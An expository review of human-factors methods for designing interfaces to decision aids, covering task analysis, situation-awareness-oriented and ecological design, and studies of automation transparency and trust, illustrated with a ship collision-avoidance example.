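A list of 116 requirements for one wharf is too long to show on a screen all at once, and GDTA does not rank them. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues report the same problem with a display for supervisors of automated collision avoidance. Their task analysis identified what information to make available but not how much of it to show, or when. Showing everything would probably overload the supervisor, but single items might not explain what the system was doing.

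They proposed starting with the system's decision and planned actions, since a supervisor probably wants to know first whether the system can avoid the collision. The supervisor can then work backwards to the analysis behind the decision, and finally to the raw data. This order suits someone who wants to understand a decision, but it is less suitable for finding a vessel that the system never detected, because a plan that ignores the fishing boat will look safe. For the cargo ship, I would therefore keep the question of missing traffic next to the recommendation.

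Analysts can also shorten the list by separating what operators need at a given moment from everything they might ever need. According to van Doorn, Rusak and Horvath (2017), in *A situation awareness analysis scheme to identify deficiencies of complex man-machine interactions*, the awareness that a situation requires is a subset of the information needs that a task analysis identifies. They studied people who manage shipping traffic and found that this subset varied considerably with the context and the operator. A fixed ranking would therefore sometimes be wrong.

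For human supervisors of robot swarms, *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) recommends grouping requirements by the kind of knowledge they involve. Grouping makes a long list easier to turn into a display, but it doesn't show which items matter most. Analysts can test that more directly by asking experts whether a plausible change in an item would change their decision. For example, a ship's officer would accept a recommended turn whether it cleared a tanker by 1.1 miles or 1.3, so a small change in that distance matters little. A fishing boat on the new course, however, could reverse the decision.

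### Would another analyst get the same list?

Nasser-Dine reviewed 87 studies and found no complete, explicit procedure for carrying out goal-directed task analysis (GDTA). The steps were in the same order across the studies, but there was little guidance on how to recognise a goal or decide which level a requirement belongs to. In an air traffic control analysis, "projected time in airspace" was classified as level 2, although a projection should be level 3, and in an analysis of army platoon leaders, "enemy combat power" was classified as level 3, although it is not a projection. "Fuel sufficiency" could be level 2 or level 3, because whether there is enough fuel depends on how far the vehicle still has to go.

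The closest approach in the ship example is just as hard to assign to a level. The officer can read it off the radar as a number, which looks like level 1. Comparing it with the half-mile limit is level 2. But the number is a prediction of where two ships will be in 20 minutes, so an analyst could reasonably put it at level 3.

Endsley and Debra Jones, who wrote a standard handbook on the method, advise analysts not to spend long on such questions, because collecting all the information and learning how operators use it matters more. Nasser-Dine replies that the wrong level can lead to the wrong remedy. Operators who fail to notice something may need a better alert, while those who fail to foresee it may need a display that predicts it. Both points are reasonable, and the analyst can address both by recording what the operator does with each item. A designer doesn't need a label for the level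 if the record shows that the officer compares the closest approach with a limit and must remember that the figure assumes steady courses.

To make the sorting more consistent, Nasser-Dine devised rules based on ISO 15939, an international standard for measurement, and applied them to parts of two existing analyses, one from air traffic control and one from the military. These trials showed the rules could be used, but not that two analysts working separately would reach the same answers. Nasser-Dine then combined the standard with good practice from earlier studies into a step-by-step procedure for the whole analysis.

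Sorting rules cannot recover a requirement that the analyst never recorded, so it helps to have two analysts work independently and compare their lists. Two of the researchers in the study by Aylward and colleagues did this with the themes they found in their interviews. Precise wording also helps. In *Mission-oriented situation awareness information requirements of submariners*, Wang, Yu and colleagues criticize earlier studies for not defining their information items precisely. "Traffic" could mean every vessel on the radar or only those that might come within half a mile, so two analysts could both list it and mean different things.

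### Failures that nobody has seen

Experts can describe the work they have done, but a new aid changes that work and can fail in new ways. An officer who has never used the aid is unlikely to mention that it might be running without radar. The engineers who built it would know, so the analyst should also ask them what data and assumptions the aid relies on, and when those assumptions fail.

Analysts sometimes ask experts about a job that does not exist yet. *Situation awareness information requirement for marine engine room monitoring* reports interviews with 31 experts, who averaged almost ten years at sea, about monitoring a ship's engines from a future control centre on shore. Such experts know engines well, but they can only guess what it will be like to supervise one without hearing it or feeling it vibrate.

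Analysts can work more systematically by going through the tasks and asking how each could fail. Zhou and colleagues took their nine tasks from conventional ships, considered how remote control would change them, and had expert panels discuss the errors that might result. *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships* (2019) likewise used a hierarchical task analysis to identify possible human failures while the system was still being designed. *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* (2019) analyses the tasks of people and machines side by side. In the ship example, analysts using this approach would ask what the officer has to do if the aid's AIS data stops arriving, and how the officer would find out.

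These methods still depend on somebody imagining the failure, so analysts also need to watch people use a prototype. The navigators in the study by Aylward and colleagues regarded the aid as a way to visualise how a traffic situation might unfold, which most navigators now find difficult. An analyst who saw the aid only as a source of advice to accept or reject could have overlooked this use.

However, those trials took place in calm weather and good visibility, so they would not reveal everything an officer needs when the advice is wrong. To find out, an analyst could remove the fishing boat from the aid's data in a simulator without telling the officer, then see whether the officer notices it is missing and what information they used to tell. If nobody notices, the analyst can ask afterwards what would have helped and add it to the list.

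## How do requirements become an interface?

A list of requirements leaves most of the interface undecided. The designer still has to choose where each item goes, what form it takes, and whether the operator sees it all the time, on request or only as an alert. SA-oriented design, which Endsley and her colleagues developed, offers principles for making these choices. The principles are based mainly on Endsley's model of how people build awareness, so the reason behind each one matters as much as the rule.

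### The main principles

Designers should group information by the operator's goals. Ships, aircraft and control rooms usually get their equipment one system at a time, each with its own display. Endsley, in *The Role of Situation Awareness and Cognitive Engineering in Future Weapon Requirements*, calls this a fatal flaw because the decision maker has to combine the data. An officer with radar, AIS and the chart on three screens has to find a tanker on each one and remember the first while looking at the third. A display built around the goal of passing other vessels safely would show the radar, AIS and chart data on one map.

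The display should also show level 2 meaning directly. An officer can work out from a tanker's range, bearing, course and speed whether it will pass too close, but this takes time and working memory. A computer can show "0.14 miles, limit 0.5" instead, but the officer then no longer sees the data behind the figure. *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for the control room at Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory. A display there may reduce a tree of safety conditions to "met" or "unmet", but operators must be able to open the tree and see the individual conditions.

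Projection needs support because it is mentally demanding, especially for novices. Hill and colleagues give the example of a cavity, a chamber that uses radio waves to accelerate particles. If operators can see its temperature rising over time, they may be able to act before a safety interlock trips. A single temperature reading would not show them that they had a decision to make.

An operator working on one goal can lose track of the others, as the crew of Flight 401 did, so some information about every goal should stay in view. Fermilab's operators have "comfort displays" for this, visible to the whole crew. The guide limits them to critical information about the beam and equipment, because an overview of everything is hard to take in at a glance.

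Operators can miss information that is on the screen. Endsley reports that failing to monitor or observe data that was present was the largest single cause of situation awareness errors, at about 30 percent. Bright colours, flashing and sound can help, but they attract attention whether or not the event matters. If every new radar contact flashes, the officer will learn to ignore flashing. Designers should therefore reserve these signals for cues that ought to change the operator's goal.

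Finally, designers have to be careful about what they filter out. Suppose a fishing boat without AIS is stopped three miles from the cargo ship, 20 degrees to the right of its heading. On its present course the ship would pass just over a mile from the boat, so a filter that hides everything passing more than a mile away would remove it. But the recommended turn points the ship straight at the boat. A filter set in advance cannot allow for every action the officer might consider, so it can hide information that is irrelevant to one action but decisive for another.

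These principles can conflict. An overview of every goal, for example, takes up space that the designer also needs for the details of the current goal.

### The officer's screen

To decide how to present each requirement, the designer can ask what would happen if the officer did not see it. If the officer could not judge the advice without it, it stays on the screen. If it only adds detail, it can wait for a request. It triggers an alert if it could change while the officer is looking elsewhere and the change might reverse the decision. For the ten requirements in the ship example, this might give the following design:

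| Requirement | Always visible | On request | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, course and speed of each vessel | Symbols on the chart, with lines to their positions in six minutes | Names and exact figures | None |
| Source and age of each track | Different symbols for radar, AIS or both | Time of the last update | A nearby track stops updating |
| The recommended turn, and any change to it | The angle, and a dashed line for the new course | Earlier recommendations | The recommendation changes |
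| Closest approach on the present course | The smallest distance, beside the limit | Distances for other vessels | The distance falls below the limit |
| Whether the turn complies with the rules | "Give way: tanker to starboard" | The rule that applies | The turn would break a rule |
| Whether the aid has all the relevant traffic | Number of radar contacts left out of the advice | Which contacts they are | A missing contact lies near the new course |
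| Closest approach after the turn | The smallest distance, beside the limit | Distances for other vessels | None |
| Time left for a safe manoeuvre | Minutes remaining | The assumptions behind the figure | Five minutes remain |
| New conflicts that the turn would create | A mark where the new course passes too close | Time until the conflict | A new conflict appears |
| How the advice will change if a vessel alters course | Nothing | The result of a change that the officer tries out | None |

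A chart fills most of the resulting screen. It shows the tanker ahead and to the right, with a line pointing across the cargo ship's path. The dashed line of the recommended course runs through the fishing boat's symbol, where a red mark shows the conflict. A narrow panel beside the chart gives the recommended turn, the time left, and the smallest passing distance, which is 0.14 miles before the turn and zero after it because of the boat. It also shows that the advice leaves out one radar contact.

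The chart shades water that is too shallow, because the officer's goals also include not running aground. A strip along the top shows the depth under the ship and the state of the steering and engine. To find out what the tanker's crew intend to do, the officer can select its symbol, read its name and call it by radio.

This design works only if the screen receives radar tracks directly. If the aid supplied all the data, the fishing boat would be missing from the chart as well as from the advice. The alerts also depend on a limit that suits the waters. In a crowded strait, ships may have to pass within half a mile of each other all day, so the officer needs to be able to see and change the limit.

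A screen that shows only "turn 20 degrees to starboard" and an accept button meets one of the ten requirements, and only in part, because the officer cannot tell whether the recommendation has changed. A careful officer would still look at the radar and find the boat. But accepting the advice takes one press, while checking it means leaving the screen and combining information from other equipment.

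In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison distinguish command displays, which tell users what to do without giving reasons, from status displays, which show what is known about the situation. They cite research by Andre and Wickens in which people understood the state of a system more accurately with a status display. The proposed explanation is that a command makes people work out what situation might justify the response.

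A command can still be the better choice when there are only seconds to act. An airliner's collision-avoidance system tells pilots to climb or descend because they would have no time to compare options, whereas the ship's officer has about 12 minutes.

### Recommending, showing consequences and critiquing

An aid that recommends an action gives the officer something to verify. The officer starts with a turn of 20 degrees and looks for reasons to accept or reject it, so other turns may never come up. An aid that shows consequences instead lets the officer compare several options. For the cargo ship, it might show how close each turn to starboard would bring it to the other two vessels, if the officer made the turn at once:

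| Turn to starboard | Closest approach to tanker (miles) | Closest approach to fishing boat (miles) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| 10 degrees | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 20 degrees | 1.1 | 0 |
| 30 degrees | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 40 degrees | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The officer can see that a 40-degree turn gives both vessels plenty of room. A 10-degree turn just meets the half-mile limit, but the tanker's crew might not notice it. But the table leaves out slowing down, so an officer who relies on it may not consider that option.

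A critiquing aid points out problems with a plan after the officer has made it. Suppose the officer decides to turn 20 degrees to port. The ships would pass more than 0.8 miles apart, which looks safe, but the cargo ship would cross ahead of the tanker. The collision rules require the vessel giving way to avoid this if circumstances allow, so the aid would point it out. The officer has to search for a solution first, and the critique then directs attention to what that search missed.

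Critiquing takes longer, and the officer has to enter the plan. The officer might also mistake silence for approval, since an aid without radar data would raise no objection if the officer proposed turning 20 degrees to starboard.

*Show me the evidence* divides attempts to reduce overreliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the system. Showing consequences and critiquing belong mainly to the first group. The best evidence on how such designs affect experts' reasoning comes from *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), in which 32 professional pilots chose where to divert a flight in an emergency.

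One version of their system ranked the nearby airports and recommended up to three once the emergency began. Another made no recommendation but highlighted possible problems at each airport, such as a wet runway, even during normal flight. A third gave these hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency, and a fourth had no AI. Pilots thought more about matters beyond the system's limits when they had the continuous hints, and they decided faster when they had both hints and recommendations.

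This suggests that the timing of advice matters as well as its content. An officer who has already been following the traffic on the chart can compare a recommendation with what they know. The hints did not always have this effect, however, and Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of reasoning could be disrupted.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 35 medical providers on 12 simulated cases of injured patients. The providers had limited time to decide whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They were more likely to be right when AI gave them both a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than when they had no AI. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions, but the results with the summary alone and with both did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish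 that the recommendation made the difference.

The recommendations appeared at the end of each case, when many providers had already made an initial decision, and some used them as a check. This is close to critiquing, but a critique would respond to the provider's choice. Mastrianni and colleagues also discuss two earlier studies suggesting that people under time pressure stay close to whichever comes first, the AI's recommendation or their own decision. If so, an officer in a hurry may dismiss a good critique. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer also did not help overall in the heart-sound experiment.

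None of these studies shows how long an operator should keep looking before acting. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* says it is an open problem how interface feedback should help people decide how much to search and when to stop. On the ship, the time remaining at least sets a limit. With 12 minutes left, the officer can compare several turns, and a recommendation becomes more useful as that time runs out.

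### Ecological interface design

The main alternative to SA-oriented design starts from the system and its surroundings. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) focused on events that neither operators nor designers had foreseen, which they considered the main cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, engineers tried to improve control rooms by choosing a set of possible events and working out what operators would need to diagnose each one. Vicente and Rasmussen pointed out that this method cannot cover events that nobody anticipated.

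Their solution is to display the constraints of the work domain, the relationships that hold when everything is working properly. Suppose a pump adds 10 litres of water a second to a tank and an outlet removes 6. The volume should rise by 4 litres a second. If it rises by only 1, 3 litres a second are unaccounted for. An operator who can see all three rates can tell that something is wrong, even if no designer thought of that particular leak. An operator who could see only the water level would see the tank filling as usual.

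Designers use work domain analysis to find these relationships. They arrange the results in an abstraction hierarchy, which for an industrial plant has five levels, from the plant's purposes down to the appearance and location of its equipment. An operator can start with a purpose that is not being met and work down to the equipment responsible, ignoring the rest of the plant.

The form of the display depends on how people process information. Vicente and Rasmussen describe an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik in which people judged size either by eye or by arithmetic. More of the people using arithmetic got exactly the right answer, but their answers varied over ten times as much because some were very wrong. Designers of ecological displays therefore try to make relationships visible, so that operators don't have to calculate them. These displays let operators act on them directly,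 give each constraint a consistent visual cue, and show the whole hierarchy for problems that require reasoning.

For the cargo ship, the designer might draw a ring of possible headings around its symbol and shade those that would bring it within half a mile of another vessel. At 12 knots, the shading for the tanker covers headings from about 13 degrees left to 7 degrees right, and the shading for the fishing boat covers those from about 10 to 30 degrees right. If a shoal blocks everything beyond 60 degrees right, the officer can see a clear gap between 30 and 60. The recommended turn falls in the middle of the fishing boat's shaded section. The ring remains useful if the aid stops working, because it doesn't need a recommendation to show which headings are clear.

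The display could also show the rudder angle beside the rate of turn. If the rudder is well over and the ship is barely turning, the officer can see that the usual relationship between the two no longer holds. The cause might be a steering fault, shallow water or something no designer considered.

Both approaches avoid organising displays by sensor, connect information to goals, and aim to reduce unnecessary calculation for the operator. For this ship, either could produce a chart showing the tanker, the boat and the shoal together.

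Ecological and SA-oriented design conflict over how much to show. Vicente and Rasmussen want the interface to show every constraint relevant to the system's goals, because nobody can know in advance which will break. SA-oriented design gives priority to what the operator needs for known decisions and keeps other details available. The two approaches also differ over summary figures. "Closest approach 1.1 miles" shows the officer directly what the data mean, but if the tanker's reported speed is wrong, the figure will be wrong too, without looking unusual. An ecological designer would also display the values used to calculate it, so that the officer could see when they were inconsistent.

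The ecological approach gives less help with turning an analysis into a screen. *Methodology Comparison for Designing a Decision-making Support System* (Reitsma, Van Paassen and Mulder, 2019) compared it with applied cognitive work analysis for designing an aid for airline pilots. Both methods start from a functional model of the work, but Reitsma and colleagues preferred applied cognitive work analysis because its model was easier to extend and its steps from model to display requirements were more structured. The study compared methods, so it does not show which would produce better displays. Reitsma and colleagues still agree with Vicente and Rasmussen that designs based on fixed tasks suit stable conditions and can fail when something unexpected happens.

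On the ship, a designer could keep the ring of headings always visible and use the requirements table to decide what should trigger an alert. The display would then show unforeseen problems without making them all equally prominent.

### From a memory error to a naval display

A US Navy project called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress shows how one requirement became part of a screen. The Navy started the project after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype for the two officers who direct a ship's air defence.

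In simulated missions, officers forgot or confused what aircraft were doing. They recalled a descending aircraft as climbing, or mixed up track 7003 with track 7033. With the existing equipment, they had to remember earlier speeds and altitudes and compare them with the current ones. The designers concluded that officers needed to see at a glance what an aircraft had been doing.

To meet this requirement, they designed the "track profile", a graph of the aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship. The graph replays the aircraft's path whenever an officer selects that aircraft, so the officer can see a climb or descent without remembering it. It also shows the reach of the ship's and the aircraft's weapons, because officers needed to know whether either could hit the other.

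The designers chose not to filter the data, and officers who had tried earlier versions wanted access to the raw values before deciding to fire. Another part of the screen, the "response manager", showed each planned action as a bar covering the distances at which it would work, with a pointer for the aircraft's current distance, so an officer could see what to do next and why it was time to do it.

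Eight expert teams tried an earlier version of the system, but the test could not isolate the effect of the track profile. Another display in that version used coloured squares to show how well an aircraft matched the typical features of a threat. The designers had good reason to include it, since feature matching accounted for 87 percent of the information exchanges in which officers assessed a situation. But in the test, the officers did not like the squares or use them as intended, so Morrison and colleagues dropped them from the next version. The track profile supported the same kind of matching, and the officers rated it highly.

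## What should the interface show about the aid itself?

The coloured squares that the Navy dropped showed part of how the aid reached its results, but officers did not use them as intended. Showing how an aid reaches its results therefore does not always help the operator decide. Designers need to find out which facts about an aid are useful to operators, and whether operators need them during the task or afterwards.

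Endsley, in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, distinguishes transparency from explainability. Transparency means showing, during use, what the aid is doing and will do next, which supports situation awareness. Explainability means giving reasons for what the aid has already done, which mostly improves the operator's mental model. On the cargo ship, a line that reads "AIS only, no radar" makes the aid more transparent. A replay after the watch that shows why the aid recommended turning rather than slowing down makes it more explainable, and should help the officer predict its advice on later voyages.

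The National Academies committee makes the same distinction. It expects operators under time pressure to rely on transparency, because they cannot take in a long explanation, but thinks those with more time can use an explanation when deciding. In practice the two overlap. "Tanker to starboard, so give way" is a reason, but an officer can read it in two seconds, and many researchers count such short reasons as part of transparency.

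Aids that learn make both more necessary. Someone who has studied a fixed aid can rely on the same mental model for years, but an update to a learning aid can suddenly make that model wrong. The committee reports that researchers disagree about what to do. Some want more information on the screen during use, since training cannot keep up with the aid. Others reply that people in demanding military work are too busy to evaluate a system while using it, so they have to learn about it beforehand or in debriefings. The right choice seems to depend on what the operator needs to know. An officer can learn in a debriefing how the aid weighs a turn against a change of speed, but the screen has to show that the AIS data stopped arriving a minute ago.

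### Two frameworks

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed a three-level model of what an interface should show people who work with "agents", meaning robots and software that plan and act with some independence. At level 1, the interface shows the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. At level 2, it shows the agent's reasoning and the constraints the agent considered. At level 3, it shows what the agent expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain the prediction is.

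These levels resemble Endsley's, but Chen and colleagues treat them as separate aspects that do not build on one another in the same way. A designer can therefore leave one out. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its predicted result.

Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, apply the three levels to explanations of AI in general, including software that classifies images and has no plans to reveal. Their level 1 covers what the AI received and what it decided, and level 2 covers why. Level 3 covers what the AI will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, and what would have to change for it to reach a different result. They also move goals from level 1 to level 2, because a goal helps to explain an action. For the ship, the two frameworks might produce these messages:

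| Level | Chen model | SAFE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal: pass at least half a mile clear. Plan: turn 20 degrees to starboard. | Input: AIS track of one tanker. Output: turn 20 degrees to starboard. |
| 2 | The tanker is to starboard, so this ship gives way. | The turn is 20 degrees and not 10, because the tanker's crew might not notice 10. |
| 3 | Closest approach will be 1.1 miles if the tanker holds its course. | With a fishing boat on the new course, the advice would be 40 degrees. |

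The level 2 SAFE-AI message compares the turn with an alternative because people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. An officer who asks "Why 20 degrees?" may mean "Why not slow down?", and then an answer about the tanker's bearing doesn't help. Sanneman and Shah advise designers to work out which alternatives users are likely to have in mind.

The frameworks also differ in where the content comes from. Chen and colleagues drew their categories from Endsley's levels, a standard model of software agents' beliefs, desires and intentions, and research on what people need to know about a machine to trust it appropriately. A designer who follows their model knows to show the agent's reasoning, but not which reasons a particular operator needs. Sanneman and Shah begin with the user and recommend a goal-directed task analysis. The designer then picks out the requirements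 that concern the AI and chooses a technique that can meet them.

The aid adds three requirements to the officer's list, including whether it has data on all the relevant traffic, but none of them concerns the aid's reasons. A designer who began with the Chen model instead would probably display the reasons on the ship's screen and might not show whether any traffic is missing.

The two starting points are compatible. *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) uses a task analysis to derive requirements for supervisors of automated collision avoidance, then arranges them by the four stages of automation. The resulting layers show what the system has perceived, how it has interpreted this, what it has decided and what it plans to do.

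### When the operator and the aid have different pictures

Human factors researchers say a team has good situation awareness when each member knows what their own job requires. Shared awareness covers the information that more than one member needs. The officer and the aid both need the positions, courses and speeds of nearby vessels, the minimum passing distance and the turn the officer has chosen. Only the officer needs to know how tired the lookout is.

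In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley sorts the information that people and AI need to share into taskwork, agent and teamwork awareness. On the ship, taskwork awareness would include the traffic, agent awareness would include whether the aid is receiving radar data, and teamwork awareness would include who watches the tanker once the turn has begun.

Designers can compare what the officer knows with the data the aid uses, and look for differences that would change the decision. They can do this without settling whether a machine can be aware. Endsley denied in 2015 that a display can be aware of anything, though she now writes of awareness shared between people and AI.

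Such differences arise easily when the two have different sensors. On the cargo ship, only the radar detects the fishing boat. Conversely, a ship behind a headland may be invisible to radar while its AIS signal still gets through. Each picture is accurate but incomplete, and neither shows what it is missing. An aid without radar data cannot report which radar contacts it lacks, so another part of the system has to compare the two sets of tracks and display the result.

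Agreement between the officer and the aid can also be misleading. If the tanker broadcasts a wrong position over AIS and both rely on it, both will be wrong about where the tanker is. This is a reason to show the source of each track even when their positions match.

The operator also needs a way to give the aid information. If the officer learns by radio that the tanker is about to turn, the aid will keep assuming a steady course unless the officer can correct it. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) extends the Chen model to cover this. In its example, a planning agent takes three constraints into account, and the operator knows that one is irrelevant. Because the operator can see the constraints, they can tell the agent to ignore that one.

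### Do people understand the aid better?

The 2018 article also describes an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues on a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot on four versions of its display. The first version showed the robot's state, surroundings and goal. The second added the main reason for the robot's current action, such as saving time. The third added predictions, and the fourth added information about uncertainty.

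When questioned, participants understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better with the third version than with the second, even though both versions displayed the reasons. Perhaps a reason such as "saving resources" is easier to understand beside a forecast of what will be left. The gain in comprehension was modest, since the display version accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in scores. Also displaying uncertainty brought no further improvement, and reported workload did not change. Another Army experiment found no significant difference in awareness among three transparency displays.

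Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, had 48 people watch a person and a software-controlled robot work together in Minecraft. The researchers interrupted the game every two minutes to ask questions. Viewers saw no explanation, a short phrase giving the robot's current decision, or a decision tree, a branching diagram of the robot's rules. The explanations made no difference to what viewers perceived (level 1). Both kinds of explanation improved their understanding of the robot (level 2), but only the tree significantly improved their predictions (level 3).

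Experienced navigators showed a similar benefit. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 navigators interpret the output of an autonomous collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, plans, reasoning and inputs. More transparency improved awareness without increasing mental workload. Complex traffic generally made awareness worse, but with a more transparent display the navigators still understood the system's reasoning well.

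These experiments mainly tested what people knew about the machine. An officer could answer every question about the aid, correctly explain why it recommends 20 degrees, and still not know about the fishing boat.

### Do they make better decisions?

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested operators' decisions directly. College students directed several unmanned vehicles with the help of a planning agent whose recommendations were sometimes wrong. The interface showed basic plan information, then added the agent's reasoning, and finally added projections with their uncertainty.

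Adding reasoning increased correct acceptance of the agent's advice by 11 percent and correct rejection by 12 percent. Adding projections and uncertainty increased correct acceptance by another 2 percent and correct rejection by another 14 percent. The projections and uncertainty therefore helped mainly when the agent was wrong, which is when an operator's judgement matters most. The students did not take longer or report more workload. Mercado and colleagues measured performance, trust and workload but not situation awareness, so their experiment does not show whether better awareness produced the improvement.

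A follow-up by Stowers and colleagues separated uncertainty from the other projections. People again performed best when the screen showed everything, but this time they took significantly longer to respond.

Paleja and colleagues found that the benefit of explanations can depend on skill. In their second experiment, 30 people built a house in Minecraft with the robot's help. The 13 slower builders, whom the researchers called novices, finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but gained nothing from the decision tree. The 17 faster builders took longer with explanations than without them. They may have already had a good idea of what the robot would do and been distracted by reading about it.

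This is weaker evidence than the contrast suggests. The groups were small, and the researchers formed them only after seeing that people's speeds when building alone fell into two clusters. Also, the first experiment measured awareness in people who were only watching. Builders had to divide their attention between the house and the explanation, so they may not have gained the same awareness.

In two experiments by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy while an agent called RoboLeader recommended changes of route. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third saw both the reason and how old the information was. In the first experiment, where participants had no other information about the new route, adding a reason improved their choices and made them less likely to accept recommendations uncritically. Participants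 who also saw the information's age did about as poorly as those who saw no reason.

Wright and colleagues suggest that the age was hard to interpret. An hour-old report of fog could mean that the fog has since cleared or thickened. The officer also needs to know the age of a track, but a number alone may not be enough. For a ship travelling at 12 knots, the interface could show what the delay means with the message "No update for 3 minutes: position may be wrong by 0.6 miles."

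In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. This time the reasons did not clearly help anyone, and they seemed to harm the performance of people who said they tended to trust automation.

### Facts about the world

One interpretation of the RoboLeader results is that "Dense fog ahead" helped because it told participants something about the route that they could not otherwise see. On this reading, also knowing that the fog was the agent's reason added little.

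An experiment at Georgia Tech (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*) tested context of this kind separately from explanations. Ninety participants decided whether a probe should attempt a landing on Mars. An AI had worked out a trajectory from the positions of navigation satellites, the location of dust storms and the angle of entry. In two of the six conditions, participants got none of this background. In another two they could view it, and in the last two they could view it and were also asked questions about it. Everyone saw six charts of the trajectory, and in one condition of each pair participants also had to mark each chart as good, bad or uncertain. Participants gave their own decision, saw the AI's, and then made a final choice.

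Participants' first decisions agreed with the AI's about 60 to 85 percent of the time without the background and about 80 to 95 percent of the time with it, although nobody had explained how the AI worked. Marking the charts did not significantly improve agreement and tended to make the task more frustrating. Final agreement was about 90 percent with or without the background.

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that context reduced overreliance, because people without it changed their minds more often to match the AI. But the AI in this experiment was always right, so switching to its answer was always correct. The experiment shows that context helps people reach a sound decision by themselves, but it did not test whether context helps them reject a bad recommendation.

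Better evidence on that comes from a study of 48 people with air traffic control experience, described in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021). An aid recommended how to keep aircraft apart, and it was perfectly reliable until it sent one aircraft into the path of another. Controllers' radar shows traffic from above. Half the participants also had a side view that showed the aircraft's heights and the recommended manoeuvre. This group handled the first failure much better than the others, scored higher on questions about the traffic, and did slightly better when the aid was right.

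The recommended turn towards the fishing boat is the same kind of failure. Wickens counts the side view as transparency because it shows the data the aid is processing. But the side view does not show the aid's reasoning, and it would be useful to a controller working without an aid.

Transparency in an aid that gives advice has helped most when it showed operators information they needed, could not otherwise see, and could interpret at once. It has helped less, or done harm, when people already knew enough, when the information was ambiguous, or when reading it took attention from a demanding task.

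The benefit of transparency may also depend on the kind of automation. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three simulator experiments with licensed nuclear crews. The first two appear to confirm that transparency helps when individual components, such as controllers and interlocks, are automated. Support for the principle was less clear in the third, in which software ran whole procedures and had its own displays.

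### The cost in time

Most of the studies that the National Academies committee reviewed found that people did not report more workload with a more transparent display, though at least one found an increase. But a more transparent display can slow people down without raising their workload ratings. Stowers and colleagues found slower responses with no increase in workload. Van de Merwe and colleagues also found no increase in workload, but their navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions when the display included its reasoning.

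The designer could put the longer reasons behind a button. The few extra seconds they take hardly matter to an officer with 12 minutes to decide, but they could matter a great deal to one who looks up from the paperwork with two minutes left.

In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) propose that the interface make such adjustments itself. After reviewing 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships, they outline a system that would estimate the operator's workload from signs such as slow responses, then change the detail and timing of explanations to suit the risk. This could spare a busy operator some reading. But the system could also misjudge the operator and hide something important, and the operator would have to keep track of changes in the display.

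### Trust in wrong advice

The National Academies committee cites research in which explanations increased people's trust in automation even when they contained no meaningful new information, and warns that this can lead to overreliance. One mechanism the committee describes is familiarity. If software uses the language of a pilot, people may trust it as they would a pilot, regardless of the information it gives them.

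People should trust an aid less if the interface reveals that the aid is unreliable, so higher average trust is a poor measure of success. Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency to increase trust in general. In Wright's first experiment, people reported more trust under the two conditions in which they chose worse routes. Paleja's participants rated the robot with the decision tree as more intelligent than the one with no explanation, although the tree did not help novices and explanations slowed experts down.

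Trust and good judgement can also rise together. As transparency increased, the students in Mercado's study trusted the agent more and became better at rejecting its mistakes. To tell whether an explanation informs people or merely persuades them, researchers have to include wrong advice in their experiments and count how often people accept it.

Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares conclude that explanations improve understanding more consistently than they improve trust, though their evidence on understanding comes mainly from one earlier paper. They also repeat a complaint that most guidelines on trust and transparency for ships come from subjective experience and lack empirical tests. Studies that measure several outcomes together would help. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (2026) does this in one simulator, comparing how types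 of explanation affect performance, workload, trust, awareness and preference.

### Reasons that may not be the real ones

In Paleja's experiments, the screen showed the actual decision tree that controlled the robot, so the explanation could not misrepresent the robot's rules. Many explanations lack this guarantee. LIME, a technique that Sanneman and Shah place at level 2, fits a simpler model to the behaviour of a complex classifier and uses it to estimate which features mattered. If the simpler model is a poor fit, the explanation will be wrong.

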